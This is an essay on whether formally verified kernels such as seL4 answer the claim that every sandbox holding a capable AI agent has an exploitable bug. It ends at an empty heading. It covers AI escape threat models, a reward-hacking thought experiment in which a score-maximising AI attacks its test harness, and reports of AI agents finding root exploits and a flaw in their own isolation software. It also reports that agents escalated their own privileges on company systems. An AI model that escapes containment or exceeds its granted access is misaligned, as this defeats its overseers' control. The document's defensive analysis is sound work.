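# Formally verified kernels and hypervisors as an answer to the claim that every sandbox has an exploitable bug

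## The argument that every sandbox has a bug, and the reply from proof

A sandbox is a software environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Web browsers open pages in sandboxes, cloud providers run their customers' code in them, and AI developers use them to contain agents, which are AI systems that write and run code and pursue a task over many steps. Researchers disagree about whether a sandbox can hold a very capable agent. According to the inevitable-bug argument, an agent good enough at finding flaws will get out, because isolation software has always had exploitable flaws.

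The strongest reply comes from formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program's code does only what a precise specification allows. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney, one of its creators, describes it in *seL4* (2026) as the first kernel with such a proof. If the code holding the agent has no flaws, the argument loses its main premise, but a sandbox contains more than its kernel.

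### Kernels, hypervisors and the trusted computing base

A modern processor runs code in at least two modes. In privileged mode, code can use every instruction, including those that control devices and those that set which parts of memory each program can access. If a program in user mode tries to use one of these privileged instructions, the hardware stops it and passes control to the kernel, the part of the operating system that runs in privileged mode and keeps programs apart. To open a file or send a network packet, a program has to make one of a fixed set of requests to the kernel, called system calls, and the kernel checks each request before acting on it.

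A bug in the kernel is worse than a bug in most other places because the kernel may write almost anywhere in memory. Suppose the code behind one system call miscalculates a length and writes a few bytes past the end of the memory set aside for them. The hardware does not block the write. A program that can trigger the mistake at will may be able to use it to take control of the root account, which has power over the whole machine. Security engineers call that step a local privilege escalation, "local" because the attacker already runs code on the machine, as a sandboxed agent does.

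Some sandboxes consist of one kernel with tight permissions. A virtual machine adds a second barrier. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) explains that virtualization uses processor features to run one operating system inside another and limit the inner system's control of the hardware. The inner system has its own kernel, which controls only that virtual machine. A hypervisor is privileged software beneath this kernel that runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Another program, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), handles each virtual machine's requests for disks, network cards and other devices. An agent that becomes root inside a virtual machine has compromised only the inner kernel, and still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the VMM or the hardware to escape. An agent in a container, a lighter kind of sandbox that shares the host's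 kernel, may need just one kernel flaw.

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a security claim is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold. For a container on an ordinary Linux machine, the TCB includes the Linux kernel, the compiler that translated it, the firmware that starts the machine and the processor. Microkernel designers try to shrink the TCB by keeping as little code as possible in privileged mode. They move file systems, network code and device drivers into user mode, where a fault in one does limited damage to the rest. Heiser puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines of code and typical microkernels at tens of thousands. seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

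### The premises and where they come from

In these terms the inevitable-bug argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Isolation software, such as a kernel or hypervisor, is what keeps the agent in, and the agent's code can interact with it.
2. All isolation software contains bugs, and some of them are exploitable.
3. A capable enough agent can find and exploit at least one of them.
4. Some capable agents will have a reason to try.
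5. Therefore software cannot be relied on to confine a capable enough agent.

AI researchers took up the subject well before any such agent existed. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem". He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked how to make a simulated world leakproof. Yampolskiy proposed a confinement protocol but claimed only that it might delay the harm.

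Five years later Babcock and colleagues gave the fullest early statement of the individual premises. For the second premise, they reviewed the mechanisms then in use. The operating-system sandboxes seccomp and Capsicum restrict which resources a program may use, but a search of the public vulnerability database suggested to them that such sandboxes were not yet fully secure. They considered virtual machine software such as VirtualBox and VMware better than nothing, but it had never been free of bugs, and researchers were still finding flaws that let code in the guest attack the host. Graphics processors also worried them because they have complex firmware and share memory with the host without the protections an ordinary processor has. On the third premise, they thought an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might discover vulnerabilities nobody knew about, and they wanted a container that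 would stay secure even if it did.

Their argument for the fourth premise does not require the AGI to be malicious. They imagined an AGI trained to get high scores at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run arbitrary code and set the score to the largest number that fits in its four-byte field, 2^31 − 1. If the surrounding test software converts scores to a wider number format, a still higher score becomes possible, and a system whose only goal is a high score has a reason to attack that software and then the host computer. More generally, an AGI with the goal of passing its tests, or of influencing anything beyond them, has a reason to exploit any vulnerability that would help. The tests that would show whether an AGI is safe to test may therefore be unsafe to run.

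Babcock and colleagues nevertheless did not draw that conclusion. They thought that no single mechanism was enough, but that layers of them combined with intrusion detection could solve much of the problem. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) later published guidelines for building such sandboxes. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is more pessimistic. It quotes an earlier judgement that researchers generally regard confinement as "impossible to successfully maintain", and classes powerful AI systems as uncontainable.

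That 2020 paper also cites two impossibility claims that are easy to confuse with the inevitable-bug argument. Chalmers remarks that a truly leakproof system is impossible, "or at least pointless", because people who learn nothing from an AI get nothing out of it, and whatever they do learn is a channel out of the system. This would apply even to a sandbox with no bugs. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Their proof uses Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it ever finishes. For any program, one can build a second that runs the first and then does something harmful. An algorithm that could always decide whether the second program does harm could also decide whether the first one finishes, which Turing showed is impossible.

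Yampolskiy himself points out that the theorem covers only arbitrary programs. It has little bearing on a verified kernel, because the proof covers one fixed program, the kernel itself, and does not predict what the confined program will do. The proof shows that the kernel grants only permitted requests, whatever it is asked to do.

### The arithmetic of defects and escapes

A well-known calculation supports the second premise. Heiser cites a software-engineering rule of thumb of 1 to 3 bugs per 1,000 lines of code. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* gives the size of the Linux kernel as 40 million lines, which implies between 40,000 and 120,000 bugs. The estimate is crude, because any one machine loads only some of the kernel's device drivers, most bugs are useless to an attacker, and code may have improved since the rule was coined. Heiser, allowing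 for such improvement, speaks of thousands of faults. None of these corrections brings the number close to zero.

Small size does not rule out bugs either. By the same rule of one to three bugs per thousand lines, a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines, written to ordinary standards and not formally verified, would have 10 to 36 bugs. Heiser notes that QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, commercial operating systems built on microkernels, have all had critical vulnerabilities.

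To get from bugs to escapes, let n be the number of exploitable bugs within the agent's reach, and let p be the probability that the agent finds and exploits any particular one. It misses that bug with probability 1 − p. If the bugs are independent of one another, it misses all n with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of escape = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table gives the result for several values. The rows for 21 and 948 bugs use counts from the OpenAI experiment described below.

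| Exploitable bugs (n) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 21 | 2.1% | 19% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 948 | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As p rises towards 1, the chance of finding at least one bug approaches 1 in every row except the first. The independence assumption is unrealistic, since an agent that can find one bug can probably find others like it. The limit holds without it, though, because the chance of finding at least one bug is never smaller than the chance of finding the easiest one. Patching moves a system up the table, which helps a lot against an agent with a low p, but cutting n from 948 to 21 makes very little difference against an agent with a high p.

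Layers behave in a similar way. If an agent must break three separate walls with 21 bugs each, its chance of breaking all three is the cube of its chance of breaking one. At p = 1% that is about 0.7%, down from 19% for a single wall. At p = 10% it is about 71%. As p approaches 1, so does the chance of breaking all three, unless one of the walls has no bugs, in which case the chance is zero.

The formula leaves out detection. An agent may need many attempts to escape, and its operators may notice one and switch the agent off, which is why Babcock and colleagues wanted intrusion detection alongside the layers. Detection lowers the chance of a successful escape without changing n, but it is less effective when the agent needs fewer attempts.

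### OpenAI's Linux run

Until recently, people could only speculate about p. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, provides the best current evidence for the second and third premises. It describes an automated system that searches the Linux kernel for vulnerabilities, tests whether they are real, and drafts patches. OpenAI ran the system in October using an unreleased model specialised for security work.

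The agents narrowed their search to about 2.8 million lines, some 7% of the kernel's code, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). They found 2,308 candidate flaws there, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), and reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated environments. They then produced 1,169 working exploits. Many were variants of one another, and after sorting them OpenAI counted 948 distinct local privilege escalations. Another 291 demonstrations leaked information without giving control. The whole run cost $1.21 million at API prices, or $1,279 for each distinct privilege escalation, including the search, the failed candidates and the proposed patch. The exploit alone cost an average of $359, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в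 ядре Linux* (2026). OpenNET reports that hacking contests pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for one exploit of this kind.

The count works out to roughly one working privilege escalation for every 3,000 lines searched. That rate shouldn't be extrapolated to the full 40 million lines, since the agents chose the 2.8 million because they looked promising. The figure is still unusual because it covers only bugs that demonstrably give an attacker control of the machine, while the old rule of thumb covers bugs of every sort. It is between a ninth and a third of the rule's figure.

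In July 2026, a similar system using the model GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 distinct privilege escalations for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. By October the kernel had received three more months of fixes, yet the newer model found more than five times as many, at well under half the price. The increase came from a change in the system doing the searching, not from the kernel becoming five times worse. A count of known vulnerabilities therefore measures the skill and effort of the people and machines looking, and gives only a lower bound on n. As recently as March 2026, Heiser cited about ten critical exploits a year for Linux.

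Other reports from 2026 show the same trend. TechSpot (2026) describes a chart by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman in which catalogued vulnerabilities per Linux release stay at around 500 for several years, then rise to nearly 2,000 as AI bug-hunters join in. Anthropic tested how well its models could turn flaws into working exploits, using a web browser instead of a kernel. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts with flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with a later model, Mythos Preview, it got 181 working exploits. Outside such experiments, *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's agents had used a kernel flaw to raise their own privileges.

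OpenAI tested its exploits on a standard Linux distribution with the usual protections switched on. This setup is reasonably representative of a desktop computer, but it is easier to attack than a carefully built sandbox. OpenNET reports that only 21 of the privilege escalations and 25 of the information leaks worked in the environment of Google's kernelCTF contest, which exposes much less of the kernel to attack. Hardening therefore removed about 98% of the usable flaws, but the 21 remaining privilege escalations were nearly as many as the 26 that contestants had demonstrated there in all of 2026.

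The run also produced evidence about virtual machines. The agents were looking for kernel flaws and tested their exploits in virtual machines under QEMU, a widely used emulator. When one agent's attempts to exploit a kernel flaw kept ending in crashes, the agent traced the cause to a bug in QEMU, the software isolating the experiment. It included the bug in its findings, and a later stage of the system built a working exploit for it.

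Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix bugs, but bug-hunting can only show that n is large, never that it is zero. OpenAI sent the kernel's maintainers hundreds of reports and proposed patches. Radar Digital reports that by the end of the ten-day run, the kernel included fixes for 61 vulnerabilities, developers were preparing patches for another 43, and 299 were under public discussion. Some of this progress came from other people's independent work. Faster patching will help, but the jump from 166 to 948 suggests that each model misses bugs that a stronger one can find, and a sandbox for the stronger model has to withstand those bugs. Each release also adds new code, which may contain new bugs.

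### What a proof changes

A proof can show, within limits, that a program has no bugs, because it can cover every possible input. Take a routine that should return the larger of two 32-bit numbers. There are 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, so testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. A proof needs only two cases, which together cover every pair. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the code returns the first, which is correct. Otherwise, it returns the second, which is also correct.

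A proof can mislead because it shows only that code meets its formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do, and the specification may be wrong. In the same example, if the specification had required only that the result be no smaller than either input, a routine that always returned the largest possible number would have passed.

A kernel's specification describes what each system call may do to the state of the machine, and the central theorem, functional correctness, is that the code does only what the specification allows. Engineers write the proof in a proof assistant, software that checks every step, so nobody has to rely on a person to check hundreds of thousands of lines. According to Heiser, it follows that the seL4 kernel has no stack overflows, never accesses memory outside the bounds of an array, and does not crash. The miscalculated length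 from the earlier example cannot occur, because the specification does not permit writing past the end of the memory. To guard against a poor specification, the seL4 team also proved that the specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability. In Heiser's account, verification takes the kernel out of the TCB, and users have to trust only mathematics, the proof's stated assumptions and the hardware.

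The reply to the inevitable-bug argument is therefore to deny the second premise for one particular piece of software. This does not require the agent to be weak. A proof covers every possible sequence of requests to the kernel, including those that only a superhuman attacker would think of, so a more capable agent has a higher p but still faces n = 0. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro based a programme for AI safety on this idea in *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (2023). They argued that no machine, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and they wanted proofs to govern hardware as well as software.

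But the proof rules out exploitable flaws only in the part of the system it covers. If m of the n flaws lie outside that part, the chance of escape is 1 − (1 − p)^m. When m is at least one, this chance still approaches certainty as p approaches 1. Heiser acknowledges that some of these flaws could lie in code and hardware that are assumed to be correct. The proof assumes that the kernel's start-up code and small amount of assembly code have no errors, and that the processor behaves as its manual describes. He says "all bets are off" if the hardware has a fault, or if a program can make it misbehave by overworking its memory chips.

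Andrew Dickson made a general version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs give guarantees about systems of symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would require far more accurate models of it than any available. The objection is strongest against a proof that an AI system will never harm anyone, since nobody has an adequate specification for that. It is weaker against a proof about a kernel, because source code and processor instructions are already symbols, and the gap between symbols and the physical world appears only when hardware executes the instructions. A whole sandbox falls between these two cases. It also needs device drivers, a VMM and usually a complete guest operating system, and somebody has to decide which network connections and passwords the agent may use. If the operators grant a permission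 by mistake, the agent may be able to escape through it without a kernel bug.

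## What the seL4 proofs establish

Every permission on an seL4 system is a capability, an unforgeable token that names an object and the rights its holder has over it. A program cannot read a page of memory or send a message through a communication channel without a capability for it. seL4's developers have proved that the kernel enforces these permissions, and for some processors the proof extends to the machine code. The proofs are feasible largely because the kernel does so little.

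### A kernel small enough to prove

Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes". Like other microkernels, it leaves file systems, network code and device drivers to user mode. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes one exception, the driver for the timer that produces regular ticks for the scheduler. The kernel handles threads, address spaces, messages between programs, interrupts and capabilities. Five of its six system calls require a capability, and the sixth gives up the processor. The interface is larger than the number of calls suggests, because the effect of a call depends on the object that the capability refers to.

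The kernel stores capabilities in tables that programs cannot write to directly. A program refers to a capability by its position in a table. If it makes up a position that holds no capability, the kernel rejects the call.

After start-up, seL4 hands capabilities for all the free memory, called Untyped memory, to the first user program. A program that wants a new thread must supply some Untyped memory and ask the kernel to "retype" it into a thread object. The kernel checks that the new object fits inside the memory supplied and overlaps nothing else. Because programs supply the memory for new objects, the kernel never runs out itself, whereas an ordinary kernel draws on its own reserve, which a program may be able to exhaust. User programs also decide how to share memory out, so the proof does not have to cover any policy for doing so.

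A program that holds a capability can derive others from it, with the same rights or fewer, and give them to other programs. The kernel records these derivations in a tree. Revoking a capability deletes every capability derived from it, so a single call can tear down a whole subsystem.

Other design choices simplify the proof. Most system calls first check the arguments and the caller's authority without changing anything. The kernel acts only after these checks, and from that point the call cannot fail, so the kernel never has to undo half-finished work. The verified kernel runs on a single processor core with interrupts mostly off, and checks for waiting interrupts only at chosen points. This makes it possible to treat each stretch of kernel code as one uninterrupted sequence of steps.

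### From the specification to the C code

*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser et al., 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The abstract specification, at 4,900 lines, defines the effect of every system call but not how the kernel achieves it. The executable specification, which a tool generated from the team's working Haskell prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The most detailed level is the kernel itself, 8,700 lines of C that the team wrote by hand for speed. Another tool translates the C into Isabelle, giving each statement an exact mathematical meaning.

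Scheduling shows how the levels differ. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches queues in order of priority, and threads of equal priority take turns. The C code does the same search with arrays and pointers. The abstract specification allows whichever thread the C code picks.

The general name for this relationship is refinement. A program C refines a program A if everything C can do is also something A can do. Let execution(A, s, as) be the set of observable states that A can reach from the starting state s by a sequence of steps as. Then

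C refines A if, for all s and as, execution(C, s, as) ⊆ execution(A, s, as).

There are infinitely many sequences of steps, so the team used a condition called forward simulation, which concerns one step at a time. It needs a relation R between abstract states σ and concrete states s, where R(σ, s) means that s correctly represents σ. For every operation, the team then has to prove:

if R(σ, s) holds and the concrete operation can lead from s to s′, then the abstract operation can lead from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

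If the two versions match at the start, they still match after one step, and therefore after two, and so on for any number.

As a simplified example, suppose the abstract specification treats a program's capabilities as a set, σ = {a, b, c}, and deleting b gives σ′ = {a, c}. The C code keeps them in a doubly linked list, a ⇄ b ⇄ c, where each entry points to the next and previous entries. Let R(σ, s) hold when the list in state s contains exactly the members of σ, once each, and every forward link has a matching link back. To delete b, the code points a's "next" pointer at c and c's "previous" pointer at a. The result is a ⇄ c, which contains exactly the members of σ′ and has matching links, so R(σ′, s′) holds. A full proof would also cover entries at either end of the list, where a neighbour is missing.

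If the programmer forgets to update c's "previous" pointer, reading the list forwards still gives a and c, so a test that printed the program's capabilities would pass. The proof would fail, because c still points back to b and R(σ′, s′) is false. When the code next deletes c, it follows the stale pointer and updates b instead of a. Entry a still points to c, so the program keeps a capability that it should have lost.

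Similarly, the real kernel's derivation tree is a tree in the abstract specification and a doubly linked list in the two levels below. To prove the simulation condition for the whole kernel, the team needed more than 150 invariants, which are statements that hold in every state the kernel can reach. Some are simple, such as the matching links above. Proving the invariants took far more work than proving the correspondence between levels.

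The hardest invariants concern the reuse of memory. Before reusing a block of Untyped memory, the kernel must know that nothing anywhere in the system still refers to an object inside it. It finds out by checking only whether the block's capability has any descendants in the derivation tree, which takes one pointer comparison. Three invariants make this enough:

- If one object refers to another, the second holds a reference that leads back to the first.
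- An object that holds references always has a capability pointing to it.
- A capability for an object inside a block of Untyped memory is a descendant of the block's own capability.

A leftover reference into the block would therefore imply a descendant. If there are no descendants, there are no leftover references.

The 2009 theorems establish that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. The model of user programs deliberately allows a program to make any kernel call and, between calls, to change any memory it has access to in any way. The theorems therefore cover malicious programs too. Klein and colleagues (2014) extended the result to a hand-optimised shortcut for common messages by proving that it has the same effect as the ordinary route.

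Verification also exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 found through student projects and porting the kernel to another processor before verification began in earnest. The 160 defects amount to about 18 per 1,000 lines, far above the rule of thumb of one to three, although the code was new. They were mostly typos, misreadings of the specification and places the programmers had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

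### Integrity

Functional correctness guarantees only that the kernel follows its specification. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves that the specification, and therefore the C code, prevents a program from changing anything it has no authority to change.

Their theorem is relative to a policy. A policy p sorts every object in the system under a label, usually one label for each component, and lists the rights that each label has over the others. Read, Write, Send and Receive have their everyday meanings. Grant is the right to pass capabilities along with a message, and Control is complete power over the target. A label can cover thousands of objects, so the policy for a large system may still fit on a page. Let conforms(p, s) mean that nobody in state s has more authority than p allows and that p meets the conditions given below. If the kernel handles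 one event on behalf of the running program and so moves from state s to state s′, then

conforms(p, s) ⟹ integrity(p, s, s′) and conforms(p, s′).

Here integrity(p, s, s′) means that every change between s and s′ is either within the running program's own label or of a kind that p permits. With a Send right, for example, the program may deliver a message into the registers of a thread waiting at the other end of a channel, which also wakes that thread. A Read right permits no change. The second half of the conclusion, conforms(p, s′), means that no program has gained authority beyond the policy, a property called authority confinement. Because s′ also conforms, the theorem applies again to the next event, so the guarantee holds over any number of events. The theorem also requires the kernel's invariants to hold in s, which the functional correctness proof guarantees.

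The policy has to meet these conditions:

- The running program's label must not have Control over any other label. If it did, the program could make another component act for it, and there would be no point in separating them.
- No label may have a Grant right that reaches another label, since capabilities could then spread beyond the policy.
- Every label has full authority over itself. The theorem puts no limits on what a component does to its own objects.

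Sewell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different security classifications. Each router in the device is a complete copy of Linux, with millions of lines of unverified code, and the policy gives it access to only one of the classified networks. The theorem limits what the router can change, even if an attacker wrote its code. A small program called the router manager starts and stops the routers, which requires access to both networks. This program has too much power to meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not restrict it, and somebody has to verify it separately. A sandbox for an AI agent could have the same structure, with the agent's virtual machine in place of the router. The program that sets up the virtual machine would then need the same scrutiny as the router manager.

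Working with the abstract specification made the integrity proof much easier. In the C code, when a program deletes one of its own capabilities, the kernel may update a pointer in a neighbouring list entry that belongs to another program. This update is harmless but looks like a violation of integrity. The abstract specification represents the capabilities as a tree, where the change stays within the program's own label. Because the C code refines the specification, the integrity theorem also holds for the C code.

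### Confidentiality

Confidentiality is harder to define than integrity. Comparing the states before and after a step shows whether program A changed something, but not whether the new contents of A's own memory depend on program B's secret. *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) therefore compares pairs of runs. Suppose two runs start out identical except for a secret bit held by B, which is 0 in one run and 1 in the other. If everything A can observe remains identical between the runs, whatever A does, then A cannot learn the bit.

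The formal version divides the system into partitions, one for each label, plus a partition for the scheduler. P ⇝ Q means that information may flow from P to Q. The team derives these flows from the access policy, so that P ⇝ Q holds if P has the authority to affect anything Q can observe. The scheduler may send information to every partition, since each can observe when it is running. No partition may send information to the scheduler, because the scheduler could then relay it between partitions that are supposed to be isolated.

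Let s ∼Q t mean that states s and t look the same to Q, and let P be the partition that is running. The kernel must satisfy the following condition for every partition Q and all reachable states s and t:

if s ∼Q t, and s and t look the same to the scheduler, and either P ⇝ Q is false or s ∼P t, then s′ ∼Q t′,

where s′ and t′ are any states that can follow s and t. What Q observes after a step can therefore depend only on what Q observed before, on the scheduler, and on the running partition if the policy lets that partition inform Q. This condition on single steps is equivalent to a property of whole runs called nonleakage. If s₀ is the state of the system once set-up has finished, the theorem is

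invariants(s₀) ∧ conforms(p, s₀) ∧ timer-only(s₀) ∧ safe-sharing(p, s₀) ⟹ nonleakage.

The requirements are stricter than those for integrity. The policy conditions must now hold for every label, so nothing like the router manager may remain in the system, and the program that sets up the partitions must delete itself when it finishes. The condition timer-only(s₀) requires all interrupts except the timer's to be off, because seL4 does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Device drivers must therefore check their devices repeatedly instead of waiting for interrupts.

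The condition safe-sharing(p, s₀) concerns deletion. seL4 destroys an object when its last capability is deleted, and a partition might detect that a channel it shares with another partition has been destroyed. The set-up program therefore keeps a spare copy of every shared capability where no partition can reach it, so no partition can delete the last one.

The team also had to change the kernel's scheduler, which let one partition's activity influence when another ran. They added one that gives each partition fixed-length turns in a fixed order. The seL4 project points out on its website that confidentiality holds between these scheduling partitions, not between arbitrary threads.

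Refinement can preserve functional correctness while breaking confidentiality. Suppose the specification allows the kernel to set a variable that Q can see to either 0 or 1. C code that copies P's secret bit into the variable is a valid refinement, since both values are allowed, but it reveals the secret. The team's definition of nonleakage therefore rules out any choice the specification leaves open if a program can see the outcome. Before they could prove nonleakage, they had to replace such choices in the abstract specification with what the kernel actually does.

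The theorem covers information in memory, registers and the kernel's own data. It establishes little about timing channels, which leak information through how long operations take, because the models do not include timing.

Both security theorems also depend on the system starting in a state that conforms to its policy. Klein and colleagues (2014) describe a tool for creating that state. Developers specify which program should hold which capabilities, and a set-up program creates that arrangement when the machine starts. The team proved that the set-up program's design either produces the arrangement or halts the system, but they had not yet proved that its C code follows the design.

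### From C to machine code

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler correctly translates the C code into the machine code that the processor runs. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) gives two reasons to doubt this. Tests had found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers, and even a compiler without defects might interpret C differently from the proof, because the C standard is hard to formalise and kernel programmers break some of its rules on purpose.

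One remedy would be a verified compiler. The team tried CompCert, which has its own correctness proof, but the first kernel they built with it crashed because the instructions for assembling the final program relied on a behavior of GCC, the usual compiler. More seriously, CompCert's proof uses its own formal model of C, and nobody had shown that this model matches the one in the seL4 proof.

The team therefore kept GCC and checked its output, a method called translation validation. It works as follows:

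1. A tool reads the finished binary into another proof assistant, HOL4, as a string of numbers. A detailed model of the Arm instruction set, which researchers at Cambridge had tested against real processors, gives the numbers their meaning.
2. For each function in the binary, a decompiler produces a mathematical description of what the instructions do, along with a proof that the description is accurate.
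3. Other tools convert this description, and the C model from the functional correctness proof, into the same simple language of arithmetic, memory accesses and branches.
4. Automatic solvers try to prove that the two versions of each function agree on every input that the kernel's invariants allow. For loops, the tool looks for points where the two versions can be matched up and reasons by induction from one to the next.

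Suppose a line of C doubles an unsigned 32-bit number, and the compiler compiles the multiplication to an instruction that shifts every bit one place to the left. A solver can prove that the two operations agree for all 2^32 possible values. If the compiler had mistakenly shifted by two places, the proof would fail.

The kernel at that time had about 9,500 lines of C, which compiled to 11,736 machine instructions. With GCC 4.5.1 at a moderate optimisation setting, the check succeeded for every function in the earlier proof, but system calls were 15–20% slower than at the usual setting. Klein and colleagues (2014) report that the check succeeded for 214 of 266 functions at the usual setting. They attribute 13 of the failures to shortcomings in their tool. Most of the others involved instructions for controlling the hardware, which the C model does not cover.

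Translation validation removes the compiler from the TCB because a compiler bug that made the kernel misbehave would cause the check to fail. Users have to trust the validation tool, the solvers and the model of the instruction set instead. This is a large improvement, though slightly weaker than a single proof checked end to end in Isabelle. Sewell (2014), in *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C*, set out to repeat the solvers' work inside Isabelle, but his example proof was still incomplete. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Heiser's research group, Trustworthy Systems, lists the binary result for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors. It lists only functional correctness for x86-64 processors, which are common in servers, so the compiler is still part of the TCB there.

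### The bugs that functional correctness excludes

The refinement proof for seL4 rules out buffer overflows, so no separate proof was needed. In the formal model of C, a program fails if it accesses an invalid address or breaks a rule of the language, and the refinement proof includes a proof that the kernel never fails. The tool that translates the C code into Isabelle attaches a condition to every risky operation, and the team has to prove that each condition always holds.

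A buffer overflow, such as the one from the miscalculated length in the earlier example, would violate the conditions on memory access. Even if the write landed on another valid object, it would change something that the abstract specification leaves unchanged, so R(σ′, s′) would be false.

A null dereference is the use of a pointer that points to no object, which usually crashes the program. For every use of a pointer in the kernel, the team had to prove that the pointer is not null and is correctly aligned. They did so from the invariants that no object sits at address zero and that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Together with the argument about reusing memory, these invariants also rule out using an object after it has been deleted, another common source of exploits.

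The C standard leaves the behaviour of some operations undefined, such as adding two signed numbers whose sum is too large to store. A compiler may assume that these operations never happen and remove a safety check on that basis. The translation tool generates a condition for each rule against undefined behaviour. Where the kernel breaks a rule on purpose, for instance by turning an integer into a pointer, the formal model defines the intended result, and translation validation confirms that the binary produces it.

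In a control-flow hijack, an attacker makes the processor jump to code the programmer never meant to run there. The attacker usually overwrites a function pointer or a return address, which marks where to continue when a function ends. That takes an out-of-bounds write or a write through a stale pointer, and the proof excludes both. The team also made the proof easier by banning calls through function pointers and pointers to local variables from the kernel. Compilers often store local variables close to return addresses. Since return addresses exist only in machine code, the guarantee against hijacking relies on translation validation or on trust in the compiler.

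Functional correctness also excludes errors unrelated to memory. Suppose the code for a system call does not check whether the caller has the right to make it. Every pointer is valid and nothing crashes, but the C code proceeds where the specification requires an error, so refinement fails. Missing checks on user input were among the main design bugs that Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues found in 2009. The proof also shows that every system call finishes, so no program can make the kernel loop forever.

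The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proof. After OpenAI's Linux run, a clean record alone would be weak evidence, but the proof gives an independent reason to expect seL4's record to last.

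## What the seL4 proofs assume

The theorems about seL4 hold only under certain assumptions. The seL4 Foundation, which coordinates the kernel's development, lists seven in *What the Proofs Assume*. The kernel's assembly code, its boot code and its management of caches and address translation must be correct. The hardware must work, memory must behave normally while the kernel is running, and devices must not write where they shouldn't. For confidentiality, the hardware model must also include every channel through which information can leak, though the Foundation knows that some are missing.

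### The unproved code in the kernel

The Arm kernel has about 340 lines of assembly, and the versions for other processors have a similar amount. Most of this code runs when a program enters or leaves the kernel. On entry it saves the program's registers, and on exit it loads the next program's registers and returns the processor to user mode. If it failed to reload a register, the next program could read a value left there by the previous one. If it left the processor in privileged mode, the next program would control the machine.

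The assembly layer also manages the hardware that translates addresses. Programs use virtual addresses, and the processor finds the matching physical addresses in page tables that the kernel maintains. To save time, the processor keeps recent translations in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When the kernel takes a page of memory from program A and gives it to program B, it has to remove the page from A's table and make the processor discard the old translation. If the second step fails, A can still read and write the page, although it no longer has a capability for it. The proof does not rule out this error, because its model has no TLB. The model also leaves out the processor's caches, and the proof assumes that the kernel manages the TLB and caches correctly.

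The boot code, about 1,200 lines, brings the kernel into its first consistent state. Forward simulation works only if the kernel matches its specification in that state. Suppose the boot code miscalculates where the kernel's memory ends and includes the last few pages of it in the Untyped memory that it hands to the first program. That program could retype those pages into ordinary memory and write to them, and the kernel would allow this while following its specification exactly.

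By the rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, these 1,540 lines would contain about two to five bugs. The Foundation says people have reviewed them thoroughly by hand, which should lower the number, but the seL4 project has found small defects in every class of assumed code. An agent has less opportunity to exploit the boot code than the assembly, which includes the entry and exit code that runs at every system call. The boot code finishes before any user program starts, so the agent can't send it chosen requests and can only benefit from a mistake the boot code has already made.

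Proofs could cover all of this in principle. According to the seL4 Foundation, at least two research groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, and the seL4 team proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to an executable specification, though not down to C. Nobody has yet combined these results with the main proof in one framework. The Foundation's *Development Roadmap* lists no verification project for the boot code.

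One proposal would shrink the boot code instead. In a talk listed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Daniel Schwyn of the company Neutrality suggested that a separate program should run first and pass the kernel a description of the machine's memory. On Arm, seL4 currently fixes the memory layout when developers compile it, which suits embedded boards, but servers report their layout only when they start. A clear interface would make it easier to state what the kernel requires, though the separate program would still have to describe the memory correctly.

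### The hardware and the model of it

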